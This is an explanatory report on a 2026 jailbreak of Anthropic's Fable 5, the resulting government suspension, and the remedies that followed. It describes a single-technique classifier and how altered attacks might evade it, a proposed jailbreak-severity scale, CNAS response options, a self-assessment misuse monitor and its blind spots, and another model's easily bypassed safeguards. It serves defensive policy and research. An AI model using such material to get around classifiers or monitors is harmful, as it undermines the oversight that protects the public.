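Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily after the order. According to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), the company arrived in Washington wanting to prove that it had already solved the problem. CAISI and the NSA judged its first changes inadequate, so Anthropic made more. On June 26 the government allowed it to restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, almost 19 days after the shutdown.

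The main change was a new classifier that Anthropic trained to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes it as a single filter for a single technique. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too general to help an attacker.

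The 99% figure applies only to a technique that Anthropic knew about when it trained the classifier, and the company gave no figure for altered versions. In the *Rapid Response* experiments, classifiers blocked familiar attacks more reliably than altered ones. A different method might fall outside what this classifier detects, and the attacker would then face only the safeguards that Fable 5 had at launch.

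The new classifier also wrongly flags more requests during routine coding and debugging. This matches part of Moussouris's prediction, because Anthropic blocked the technique but made the model less useful for ordinary work. Anthropic didn't say how many more requests the classifier flags, so outsiders can't judge whether the tradeoff was worthwhile. In July, Moussouris complained that "trigger-happy guardrails" stop defenders and waste computing power while software flaws remain.

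Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI could believe this and still be dissatisfied with the first changes, since strong safeguards can have a gap that needs closing. But if CAISI thought so highly of the original safeguards, the case for taking the model away from everyone looks weaker. CAISI's assessment is known here from Anthropic's summary, not from a report by CAISI.

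### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

During the dispute, the two sides had no agreed measure of how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version at the start of July. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) describes the measure as modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software.

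The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels. The lowest, CJS-0, is for jailbreaks that are only informational, and the highest, CJS-4, is for critical ones, with low, medium and high severity in between. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add the scores to get a provisional level.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
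|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many offensive tasks the technique works on | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
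| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential | The technique is public or very easy to find |

If capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 and scoring stops. Otherwise, the provisional level is a minimum, which assessors can raise if the developer has no quick fix, if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another, or if a single output is severe enough to require a response.

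Suppose a researcher spends months finding a technique that makes a model write expert-quality exploits for many kinds of software flaw, usually on the first try, and reports it only to the developer. The technique scores 4, the highest score, for capability gain, and it also scores high for breadth and ease of weaponisation. It scores 0 for discoverability, which lowers the total. If somebody later posts the technique online, discoverability rises to the maximum score and the jailbreak should reach CJS-4. Anthropic's own example of a critical jailbreak is similar. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes it as a publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks.

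The scale works less well when a researcher announces a universal jailbreak but withholds the method even from the developer. The developer can't test what the jailbreak obtains or how widely it works, so it can't confidently score the jailbreak on either of the first two axes. It also has no example to train a classifier on.

Capability gain depends on the other tools available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell just before it became public would have given an attacker something no other tool could. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw.

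By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would also be CJS-0, since weaker models could do everything in the report. Officials who believed that it unlocked dangerous abilities would have given it some capability gain, and the other three axes would then have counted towards the score. The technique was simple enough to score high on ease of weaponisation, so the final level could have been much higher. With the scale, both sides would have known what to test, but they would still have had to agree on who should test it.

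CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and score its severity. CNAS's proposed scale also has four axes. Three of them roughly match parts of Anthropic's scale: universality, the danger of what the jailbreak unlocks, and the number of people who can obtain it. The fourth, depth, is whether the jailbreak works for one message, a conversation or a long agentic task. Anthropic's scale has no separate score for depth, although an attack that fails after one answer is much less useful for a task with many steps.

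### How severity would set the speed of response

Anthropic proposes to use the scale to decide how urgently to act. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate a power grid or banking system, it would start deploying temporary protections as soon as it had confirmed the severity. For less severe ones, it would presumably have more time to build a fix that blocks fewer harmless requests. It is also setting up a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

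Anthropic's immediate response begins only after someone confirms the jailbreak's severity. In June, Anthropic and the government disagreed about severity from the start, and CNAS still considered the question unresolved on June 26. A rule that depends on confirmation would be of little use in such a case unless the two sides had agreed in advance on who decides or on temporary measures.

CNAS also recommends matching the response to the danger. Its options range from fixing the individual jailbreak, through broader changes to the safeguards and identity checks for users, to cutting off public access. The June 12 order in effect did the last of these, the most drastic option. Anthropic has since promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to share new safeguards for independent testing, which could make a milder response easier to settle on next time.

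### From July to December

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak when it tested Fable 5 in July. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that some people were nevertheless misusing Anthropic's models in ways that its other safeguards hadn't caught. The paper describes a monitoring method that Anthropic has used since June. After each answer, the system prompts the model to assess the conversation and record whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review it.

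On Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't count harmful conversations that both miss. Zhang and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, say the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods hadn't identified. It needs little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

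In September, another developer's release changed the standard for measuring capability gain. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, could build complete cyber exploits without human help. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64–100% of the time, but the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues also work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu.

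A jailbreak of Fable 5 that let an attacker do no more than GLM-5.3 allows would therefore have scored lower on capability gain in October than in June. That makes sense for a company deciding which jailbreak to fix first, since a fix does little if attackers can get the same help more easily from another model. But the lower score wouldn't mean the attacker could do less damage. If every developer used only this measure, one careless release could make the same failure look less serious in all other developers' models.

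In late November, Anthropic still described the scale on its page as an early draft. On November 30, Amodei disclosed the company's pause in general releases.

### What one case can show

The case shows that even a developer that prepares unusually hard may need a reactive fix within days, but it can't show how often this happens. People heard about this jailbreak because a major investor took it to the government, not because it was more dangerous than others. The public jailbreak that defeated DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked on requests about weapons of mass destruction, but the model's weights remain in circulation.

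The case is also weak evidence of how quickly Anthropic can respond on its own. The order lasted 18 days, longer than the 1 to 10 days the company has estimated for quick repairs, but that time included negotiations and at least one round of fixes that officials rejected. Because the suspension prevented anyone from using the technique on Fable 5, nobody can tell whether criminals would have adopted it, or whether it would have helped them find anything that a weaker model could not.
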